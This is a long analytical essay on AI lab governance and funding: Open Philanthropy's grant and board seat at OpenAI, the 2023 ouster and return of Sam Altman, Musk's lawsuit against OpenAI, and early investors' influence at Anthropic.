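Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. During that time, his description of OpenAI as an industry non-profit became outdated. In 2019 its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' earnings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

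The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft's investment gave it no vote on who sat on that board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in November 2018, testified in 2026 that she had seen the organisation as "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. On paper, the change made Karnofsky's seat more important, because he now helped to oversee a company that could raise billions and whose investors couldn't replace him.

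Karnofsky was only one of eight directors named in OpenAI's tax filing for 2020, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. The other four were McCauley, Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk.

### What did Karnofsky do with the seat?

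The fullest public account comes from Moskovitz, who talked to Karnofsky before posting in the forum thread on the seat. He said Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He gave no examples. He wasn't sure what he could legally share, and he pointed out that it is hard to show any one director's effect. Another commenter remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, mentioning that the seat had led to good changes that she couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement.

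Moskovitz's money paid for the grant, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he also claims very little. Making room for a subject in meetings is roughly what Karnofsky had planned to do in 2017. Open Philanthropy had also meant to ask whether the partnership made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities. The public answer is, in effect, that it did, but that the differences can't be named. Directors normally keep board business confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seat changed a great deal or almost nothing.

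It would help to know how Karnofsky acted when the board faced hard choices. He was a director when OpenAI took on investors in 2019, but what he argued for then isn't public. The board faced a more awkward choice about two years later, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. A senior scientist, presumably Dario Amodei, and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out. They failed, and the scientist later left to form Anthropic.

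Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was very likely still on the board when it faced this early version of the 2023 crisis. He knew Amodei better than any other director did and had presumably heard his complaints at length. But his relationship with Amodei's sister also made him the director least able to take Amodei's side without seeming biased. We don't know whether he argued for the researchers, voted against them or stayed out of it.

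### Whose seat was it?

Loeber dates Karnofsky's resignation to autumn 2021 but gives no exact day. Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Anthropic had announced its Series A that May, so he may have remained a director of OpenAI for several months while his wife was building a competitor. Open Philanthropy thus lost its director through one of the informal relationships with OpenAI's staff that it had counted as an advantage in 2017, since they would make it easier to talk.

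Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert in AI policy and director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. She had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, and many people who followed the board saw her as Karnofsky's replacement. He may well have recommended her, but Open Philanthropy probably had no right to appoint her.

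The grant page named Karnofsky personally as the new director and did not mention a successor. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of the grant was a seat "for Open Philanthropy for a few years", which suggests that the organisation had some temporary claim to it. The grant's three years ran out in 2020, and according to someone who says he contacted Open Philanthropy to check, it let the arrangement lapse. If so, Karnofsky spent his last year or so as an ordinary director, there because his colleagues were happy to have him. The grant page only summarises Open Philanthropy's reasoning, so the contract might contain firmer terms.

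By the time Toner arrived, the board almost certainly decided who held the seat. Open Philanthropy could not instruct or replace her. Sutskever doesn't seem to have thought of her as its delegate. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he recalled that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and he said he had "vague knowledge of that". The lawyer then asked about Karnofsky, his wife and Anthropic. Toner's old connection to Open Philanthropy could still make her look like the ally of a competitor.

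### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By the autumn of 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had joined in 2021, had all left that year. The remaining directors couldn't agree on who should replace them.

Toner's position was also weakening. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he told Altman at least once that he would support asking her to leave the board. A few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

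On 16 November 2023, four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, names them as Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, whom the four also removed from the board.

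Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, the smallest possible majority, so all four votes were needed, including Toner's. But four votes were a majority only because Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left the board. If those three had stayed and sided with Altman, he would have survived by five votes to four.

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. The details emerged mainly from interviews Toner gave in 2024 and from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that there was no single cause. The directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported. The complaints included these:

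- OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.
- Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which describes this, adds that he also didn't mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
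- Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which surprised the directors. He said he didn't benefit from it.
- Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Under oath, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported.

The witnesses behind these complaints were less independent of one another than they may seem. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman. He put it into a 52-page memo for the independent directors, but most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He didn't check several of her claims with the people they were about, and he said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand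 knowledge".

Much of the case therefore depends on Murati. Her criticisms are more credible because she repeated them under oath even though she had campaigned for Altman's return, which gave her little reason to vindicate the directors. The complaint about ChatGPT also has support from Zilis, who testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about it. Altman denied the general charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the court, according to California Insider. The verdict doesn't settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

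Little of this was directly about how dangerous OpenAI's models were. Even the two complaints about safety reviews concerned whether Altman had described the reviews truthfully. But the directors could do nothing useful about safety if they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about this, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher.

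### How the decision came undone

Altman was back as chief executive five days after the board announced his dismissal. The directors' first problem was Murati, who had shared her concerns about Altman with them but didn't tell her staff after the dismissal that those conversations had influenced the decision. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make the decision legitimate. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made it legitimate. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". The board soon replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

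Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire every OpenAI employee into a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's later account of the crisis. The letter demanded that the whole board resign. Murati was the first to sign, and by the morning of 20 November Sutskever had signed too. He testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from being destroyed.

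Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that its collapse would be contrary to its mission. By his account, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that moment.

The remaining directors also met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. A director who thought Anthropic was the more careful lab might have seen this as a way to save OpenAI's research while changing who ran it. The merger would also have put the family of Toner's former boss in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about merging with anyone, and the merger did not happen.

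Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman in court that Altman's conditions for returning had included removing the old board and giving Nadella a say in approving the new one. Of the four directors who had signed the dismissal, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman were also off the board at first. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when OpenAI appointed three new directors, including a former head of the Gates Foundation and a former general counsel of Sony.

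Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned about the new directors because they didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who had left. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 OpenAI broke up the team responsible for keeping superintelligent AI under human control, after key members had left. Later that year OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team. Toner and McCauley might not have prevented either decision, since a board doesn't usually manage individual research teams, but they could have demanded an explanation.

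In September 2026, former Open Philanthropy adviser Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. He doesn't hold an Open Philanthropy seat, since its grant had ended years before.

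### Did the directors waste real power?

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The firm criticised the board for moving fast, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

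The directors' worst mistake was probably saying so little afterwards. They had a long memo of examples but shared almost none of it with staff, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. The directors also named Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision in public. If she had, fewer people might have signed the letter, and Sutskever might have stood by the decision. Even Altman didn't consider the result certain, and texted Murati during the crisis that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

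The directors had a reason for secrecy, at least before the vote. Sutskever believed that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also worried about leaks, so he sent his memo in a form that would delete itself. Consulting more people would have made the dismissal easier to defend but also more likely to fail before it happened. This doesn't excuse the directors' silence after Altman had gone, when they had nothing left to hide from him.

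Critics who blame Open Philanthropy for giving up its seat without a fight in 2021 seem to me to overstate what was at stake that year, because a former Open Philanthropy employee joined the board at about the time Karnofsky left. A permanent right to appoint a director would have been more useful after the crisis, when Open Philanthropy could have named somebody new. But Altman was returning on condition that the old board left, and he and Microsoft might well have insisted that any such right end too.

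The board seats left vacant in 2023 are better evidence of neglect. With more allies, the directors might have survived Sutskever's change of mind. But they could not fill the seats by themselves while Altman and Brockman also had votes, and a compromise candidate might have blocked Altman's dismissal.

### Or did staff and Microsoft hold the power all along?

The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make 770 people work for his successor. Many of them owned a share of OpenAI's future profits, so even those with no strong view about Altman's honesty could see that a collapse would lose them money. At the trial, Sutskever valued his stake at about $7 billion, and Brockman's was worth about $30 billion. Both stakes were worth much less in 2023, and Sutskever said he hadn't been concerned about losing his.

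Microsoft had invested another $10 billion in 2023 and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control, but Microsoft could neither prevent the dismissal nor reinstate Altman. Nadella could, however, offer the staff a place to go together, with a leader they wanted and the computers they needed. Without his offer, the hundreds of people who signed the letter could only have threatened to look for separate jobs.

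Well before the crisis, the directors were also weak because they depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. Toner said she wasn't surprised to hear about ChatGPT from Twitter because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Altman also had a large influence on which matters she and McCauley could vote on.

The view that others held the real power seems to me more convincing for November 2023. With better preparation, the directors might have kept Murati and Sutskever on their side and perhaps kept Altman out. But if most of the staff had still left, they would have continued the same research at Microsoft, with no non-profit board above them. Toner's remark about the mission makes sense only if OpenAI's collapse would have stopped or slowed the work, and Nadella's offer made that unlikely.

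The same argument is much weaker for 2019. OpenAI was then a small lab without a popular product, it needed money, and it was still negotiating how much to depend on Microsoft. A director who wanted the board to receive safety reviews directly, or to have its own staff to check what executives told it, had a far better chance of getting this before the investors arrived than after. Karnofsky was on the board then, with a special responsibility for safety and governance, and may have asked for such things without success. Either way, the board that Toner joined two years later could dismiss the chief executive but had no reliable way of finding out what he was doing.

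## Do the donors behind OpenAI regret their gifts?

Karnofsky and Moskovitz have both defended Open Philanthropy's grant to the lab, though Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders. Musk regrets his gifts far more openly. He told a court in April 2026 that he had been a fool to give OpenAI money, but his reasons have little to do with whether anyone should fund a frontier lab.

### Karnofsky's answer

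On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about grants that might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI as the example people usually raised. Karnofsky accepted that, other things being equal, faster AI is bad because it gives people less time to prepare, but said "I don't think it's the only consideration". He thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents, though he didn't list any. He guessed that whatever company would have existed in its place would have cared less about the risks. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force.

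He then said that someone could think OpenAI had made the world more dangerous and still approve of the grant, because much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. That is logically sound, but it makes the defence depend on what the board seat achieved, and he said only that it had brought benefits.

The interview, Patel's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), came out on 3 January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT. Patel and Karnofsky probably recorded it before FTX collapsed in November 2022, because Karnofsky talked about Bankman-Fried as a billionaire with money to give away. If so, Karnofsky gave his fullest known verdict on the grant before ChatGPT set off a commercial race, and a year before OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman.

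He also said that Open Philanthropy studies the possible harms of a large grant until more research stops being worthwhile, and goes ahead if the benefits still look larger. "Our goal is not to avoid harm at all costs," he said. He would regret entering a field on a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be wrong. By that test, a grant can turn out badly without having been a mistake, so critics of the OpenAI grant would have to show that Open Philanthropy could have known better in 2017.

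Karnofsky sounded gloomier in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025. He rated humanity's handling of AI at "pretty close to a 0" out of 10. By then he was working at Anthropic, where his wife is president. He thought that if everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies, progress would slow a little. He would welcome that by itself, but he expected the overall result to be bad, because plenty of less worried people would take over the investment and much of the work.

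He used much the same reasoning to defend the grant. He considers speeding up AI development a downside, but thinks influence inside a lab can outweigh it. He has become more pessimistic about AI and is evidently still willing to work from the inside, although he now says the risk cannot become low without government policy. His household also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which gives him another reason to think well of this approach.

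He also argued that too many AI companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or are happy to take them. He was answering people who think every company would like to slow down but fears its rivals. If he is right, a careful lab would achieve little by dropping out of the race. But there were far fewer serious competitors in 2017, so his argument is a better reason to work at a lab in 2025 than to have funded one in 2017.

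### Moskovitz's defence and his falling-out

Before defending the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had made AI arrive sooner, because he thought OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. He even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed OpenAI down, but didn't explain how.

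The user who remembered Cotra mentioning good changes also recalled that she didn't think the grant was a bad decision in retrospect. This adds almost nothing to the case for the grant, because it is a secondhand report of an undated remark by someone who worked for the funder. She may have made the remark before the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman.

Moskovitz's forum defence is about whether the grant did harm. His later quarrel with OpenAI's leaders, described in the New York Times account of November 2026 that Jacobine quotes, was about what the lab became. The two views are consistent, since an investor who couldn't have stopped a company from being funded can still be dismayed by how it behaves. Moskovitz is not known to have said that Open Philanthropy should have kept its money.

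### The missing review

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the deeper review it planned for the end of the grant's three years. In 2023 a forum user asked whether Karnofsky had written anything about the grant five years on, and nobody could offer anything better than the podcast interview. Moskovitz relied on old messages and a conversation when he tried to defend the grant, though he could presumably have asked for any review that existed.

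Open Philanthropy had said it would carry out a review, but had not said it would publish one. It may have carried out the review privately. It may also have decided a review was pointless, since the purpose was to decide whether to renew the grant, and the grant was not renewed.

The timing would have made publication awkward anyway. The review was due in 2020, when Karnofsky was still a director of OpenAI and had a duty to keep its business confidential. A year later his wife was helping to run Anthropic, a competitor. Criticism of OpenAI from Open Philanthropy would then have looked like an attack on her company's rival, and praise for the grant would have looked like Karnofsky approving his own work. Open Philanthropy would have had these reasons to keep quiet whether the grant succeeded or failed, so its silence is weak evidence that the grant went badly.

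Open Philanthropy had presented the grant as an experiment in buying influence over a lab, but other donors later faced similar choices without knowing how the experiment had gone. The people responsible gave their public verdicts only after the grant had ended, mostly in reply to critics. Open Philanthropy could partly remedy this without revealing any of OpenAI's secrets. If staff attached probabilities to predictions about this grant, as Karnofsky said they normally did, it could publish the predictions and say which ones came true.

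### A good bet, as of Saturday evening

Some outsiders thought very highly of the grant before the crisis. In the summer of 2023, one user of the Effective Altruism Forum called it "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had ever made, judged by the good it did that would not have happened otherwise. The user argued that the board seat had made OpenAI pay more attention to alignment, for fairly little money.

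Another user objected that this ignored the race, and that the grant might have done more harm than good if it had sped the race up by even a thousandth of 1%. The reply was that so small a speed-up would be a wonderful trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although the real speed-up was probably much larger. The sceptic then said that a tenth of 1% might outweigh the benefit, but admitted that a decent argument could reverse this. Nobody had measured any of these quantities, and small changes in them determined whether the grant looked excellent or harmful.

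OpenAI soon promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment over four years, which seemed to settle the matter. "I think it's paid off prima facie," one user wrote. Another pointed out that the promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, when the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total had grown at that rate, the promised share would have been less than 0.1% of what it had by 2027. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power, so the most concrete benefit anyone had cited lasted less than a year.

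The discussion resumed the weekend after the board dismissed Altman. One user felt "a sense of doom" and saw a substantial probability of "a really major blunder", but also some chance that it would prove one of the best decisions of all time. A reader asked whether this meant the grant or the dismissal. On Saturday, 18 November, another user wrote that it still seemed like a good bet. That user worried that Altman and Brockman might start a less cautious lab, or that they might come back and remove the safety-minded directors, which they did within days.

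These comments are useful because the commenters didn't know how the crisis would end, but the comments are poor evidence about the grant itself. People's opinion of the grant rose and fell with Altman's prospects, even though nothing that happened that weekend could change what Open Philanthropy had known in 2017.

### Was it a terrible decision?

The best-known attack on the grant came in 2024, when Stephen Fowler wrote on LessWrong that it was a terrible decision. He argued that OpenAI increasingly put making AI more powerful ahead of making it safe, and that this was the default outcome because companies rarely turn down huge profits. In his view, a funder should therefore distrust a promise that will become very lucrative to break and that nobody can enforce. He wanted consequences for the people involved, including Karnofsky and Christiano, and suggested that independent outsiders re-examine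 potentially every major decision they had taken part in.

When readers asked why the grant in particular was bad, he gave several reasons:

- The influence on governance seemed underwhelming, since the board had been unable to get rid of Altman.
- The connection helped OpenAI to "safety-wash" its products, meaning that it looked more careful than it was. Fowler wasn't sure how much this had mattered.
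- The relationship led people who cared about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI. He based this on what he had seen at conferences and on job boards.
- The money went straight to an organisation that was trying to build AGI, and would have done great harm if it brought AGI closer.

He supported the last point by citing OpenAI's spending. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was therefore equal to almost a third of OpenAI's annual spending, far more than the 3% of pledged money that earlier commenters had cited when they called the seat cheap. Fowler roughly estimated that the whole grant could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or four at its 2020 budget.

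Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by citing the partnership, not a wish to speed OpenAI up. This was fair but incomplete because, as another reader noticed, Open Philanthropy had also expected the money to do some good by itself.

Shlegeris had a better reply to the complaint about governance. He argued that to justify distrusting everyone involved, Fowler had to show that the grant was obviously bad in advance. But when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave a real chance that he would not return, and if he hadn't, Fowler would probably have praised the board seat's influence. Fowler moved slightly towards this view, but answered that Open Philanthropy had a close relationship with OpenAI and so knew much more than the average bettor. However, Open Philanthropy had to decide on the grant in 2017,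 before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, a product or Microsoft's money, so it could not have used what it knew in 2023.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which stopped departing staff from criticising the company, are more damaging evidence about governance than the failed dismissal. A commenter recalled that someone had brought them to Karnofsky's attention in 2022. He answered that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. In 2025, a group of former employees told the court in Musk's case that OpenAI had forced people who left to sign such agreements for life. Until 2021, Karnofsky had been one of two directors charged with overseeing safety and governance, and these agreements would have hidden the complaints he needed to hear. He may have left before the practice became common. If it had already started, it shows how little a director could learn while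 on the board.

Fowler's point about jobs deserves more attention than it got, because the people may have mattered more than the money. The forum user who had praised the grant highly in 2023 also thought that staff with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The user thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. But if the grant was responsible for even a tenth of the effect, it removed about two and a half weeks to three and a half months of preparation time. These are guesses, and many of the same people also did safety research, but they show why the size of the grant may be a poor guide to the harm.

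One reader suggested testing Fowler's claim that everything had been foreseeable by checking whether anyone had said so at the time. Hoffman had foreseen part of it in 2017, when he warned about a race and about the endorsement, which is close to what Fowler later called safety-washing. He didn't predict that OpenAI would become a large business with Microsoft behind it, and Christiano and others gave reasonable answers to him. This shows that Open Philanthropy had heard serious objections, but not that anyone competent would have refused the grant. Fowler's case against the decision is therefore weaker than his case that it turned out badly.

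Commenters arguing about punishment returned to the missing review. One said that engineering firms often investigate failures without blaming individuals so that staff will admit what went wrong, and that threatening Karnofsky's career would only make him less forthcoming. Another replied that such investigations work because a manager can order them, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. For the grant, they were accountable mostly to Moskovitz and Tuna, who had paid for it and approved of it themselves.

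### Musk's regret

Musk pledged up to $1 billion to OpenAI and testified to giving $38 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave. The exact amount is disputed. Earlier in the lawsuit he said he gave $44 million between 2016 and 2020, and in a deposition he said $100 million. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026), he explained that his contributions were worth more than $100 million if the court counted his reputation and other help.

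Elon Musk told a jury, "I was a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup." *Elon Musk says he 'was a fool' to provide OpenAI's early funding*, by Metz and Isaac, reported that he regretted both giving the money and not playing a more active part before he left in early 2018. He had been too busy that year to attend board meetings. His experience is a useful comparison for Open Philanthropy's. Musk was a co-founder with a board seat and had promised far more money than anyone could easily replace, but he left with no control over what OpenAI did next.

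Elon Musk says he was promised a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit and share it openly. He didn't object to a for-profit arm as long as it served the non-profit and capped what investors could earn. By his account, he was enthusiastic at first, then uncertain, and finally convinced that OpenAI's leaders "were looting the nonprofit". He thought a 2020 deal that gave Microsoft an exclusive licence was the opposite of open, but Altman reassured him by text. When he learned in 2023 that Microsoft was investing another $10 billion, he texted Altman to ask what was going on and called it a "bait and switch". Altman offered him shares, which he refused because the offer "felt like a bribe".

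OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk's $38 million had come without conditions. They produced 2017 emails showing that Musk wanted a large stake in a for-profit OpenAI and the right to choose most of its board. He admitted that he had felt entitled to "initial control" because he had provided so much of the money. Since he was willing to see OpenAI make a profit under his own leadership, it is hard to believe that the change of legal form upset him most.

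### The lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and brought the case to federal court that August. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting into an ordinary for-profit company while the case went on. In February 2025 she said his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch. She later dismissed some of his claims, including false advertising, and let others go ahead. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of trying to slow down a competitor. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left the non-profit with 26% of the new company and Microsoft with 27%.

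At trial, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit structure, and award up to $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's non-profit.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the decision meant that Musk had noticed the alleged misconduct more than three years before he filed.

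The time limit is also a reason to be cautious about Musk's three phases, because he could win only if he had realised recently that OpenAI had betrayed him. He told the court that he would have sued sooner if he had thought the charity had been stolen sooner. But according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says he was a 'fool' for funding OpenAI*, jurors also saw a 2017 email in which he already called himself a fool for funding it. His regret is real, but it seems to have begun when he was losing the argument over control, years before Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

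Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He is right that the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises, since the verdict form covered only timing. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, because the result set "a precedent to loot charities", as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported the judge's view that when the time to sue ran out was a question of fact, supported by substantial evidence. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn such findings, so Musk may find it difficult to win. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026, so the dismissal stands.

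### Betrayal or bad judgement?

Musk's complaint is that OpenAI took his money for one purpose and used it for another. If its leaders had kept OpenAI a non-profit and published their work, he would have had no case, even if they had built equally powerful models just as quickly. Fowler's complaint would have been almost the same, because he objected to funding an organisation whose stated goal was AGI. Openness would have worried him more, since he thought sharing such a system with everyone was obviously dangerous.

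Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He then had to acknowledge that xAI, the lab he started in 2023, a year before he sued, is a for-profit company. He probably would not have founded another frontier lab if he had concluded that funding one was wrong. The trial could not have tested whether funding one was wrong, because the judge ruled that AI's danger to human survival was outside its scope.

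Open Philanthropy is in nearly the opposite position. It let OpenAI spend the grant on whatever it liked, and its executive director was on the board when OpenAI created the for-profit arm, so it would struggle to claim that anyone had tricked it. If the grant was a mistake, Open Philanthropy misjudged what $30 million and one vote could achieve. Donors can more easily say in public that they were deceived than that they misjudged the people they were funding, though Fowler would say that both are true of anyone who relies on an unenforceable promise.

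## What influence came with the early money in Anthropic?

Some of Anthropic's founders had already tried and failed to change a lab from the inside. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources also blamed personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

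An investor who feared AI therefore had less persuading to do at Anthropic than Karnofsky had at OpenAI. This also makes the investors' influence hard to measure, because when Anthropic did something cautious, its founders may have wanted to do it anyway.

### Tallinn's doubts

Tallinn met Dario Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes article, says that Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors. Both accounts could be true, since their first conversation may not have been about money.

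Anthropic announced the Series A on 28 May 2021, with Tallinn as lead investor and Moskovitz among the participants. Amodei said he was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission" and expected to concentrate on research for now. The announcement did not mention board seats, voting rights or conditions on what Anthropic could build.

When Tallinn said "this is proliferation", he meant that another competitor might make every lab hurry. He also worried that investing would signal approval of Anthropic. Around that time he discussed the question in a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, but their advice isn't public.

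Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work he thought made catastrophe more likely. He also expected a financial interest to bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, thinks it plausible, though he isn't sure, that pointing to investors who shared their concerns helped the founders recruit their first staff. Hoffman made a similar argument in 2017, that Open Philanthropy was lending its reputation to OpenAI.

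### A director and an observer

A lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a funding round and often joins the board. Tallinn didn't want a board seat himself. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

Muehlhauser joined the board and was a sensible choice. He knew the arguments about AI catastrophe as well as almost anyone, and his employer, Open Philanthropy, advised Moskovitz, so he could speak for the concerns of two of the main investors. But Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. If Muehlhauser had needed to vote against the Amodeis, he would have been opposing his boss's wife and her brother. Nothing suggests this affected his decisions, but someone with no ties to either family would have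 found it easier to oppose the Amodeis.

Muehlhauser left the board in 2024, apparently to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn is not known to have had any right to name a successor. As with Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI, the arrangement depended on one person and ended when he left. Muehlhauser is not publicly known to have changed any decision as a director, although board business is normally confidential.

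Moskovitz became a board observer, without a vote. The role let him monitor the lab, as Musk had wanted to do at DeepMind, but not block a decision.

Tallinn guesses that the founders offered these investors a role, even if they could have raised the money elsewhere, because they didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy. That would be an exception to the rule that a funder whose money is easy to replace gets little say. However, the founders mostly wanted such investors to leave them alone. Investors picked because they agreed with the founders could expect a friendly hearing, but they had little to bargain with once the two sides disagreed.

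### Half a billion dollars without a vote

FTX supplied about 86% of the money in Anthropic's 2022 Series B, when the company had around 40 staff. Anthropic listed Bankman-Fried as the lead investor, and two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not list Moskovitz.

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic but received only non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's largest funders, so the founders could hardly have seen him as an ordinary venture capitalist. Yet sharing their concerns was not enough to get a large investor a vote. The founders may have had doubts about him in particular, or been unwilling to give any outsider that much power.

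The restriction turned out to be lucky. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the people who took over its assets had a duty to repay its creditors. Because the shares had no votes, Anthropic didn't have to deal with a large voting shareholder that needed cash and had no interest in AI safety.

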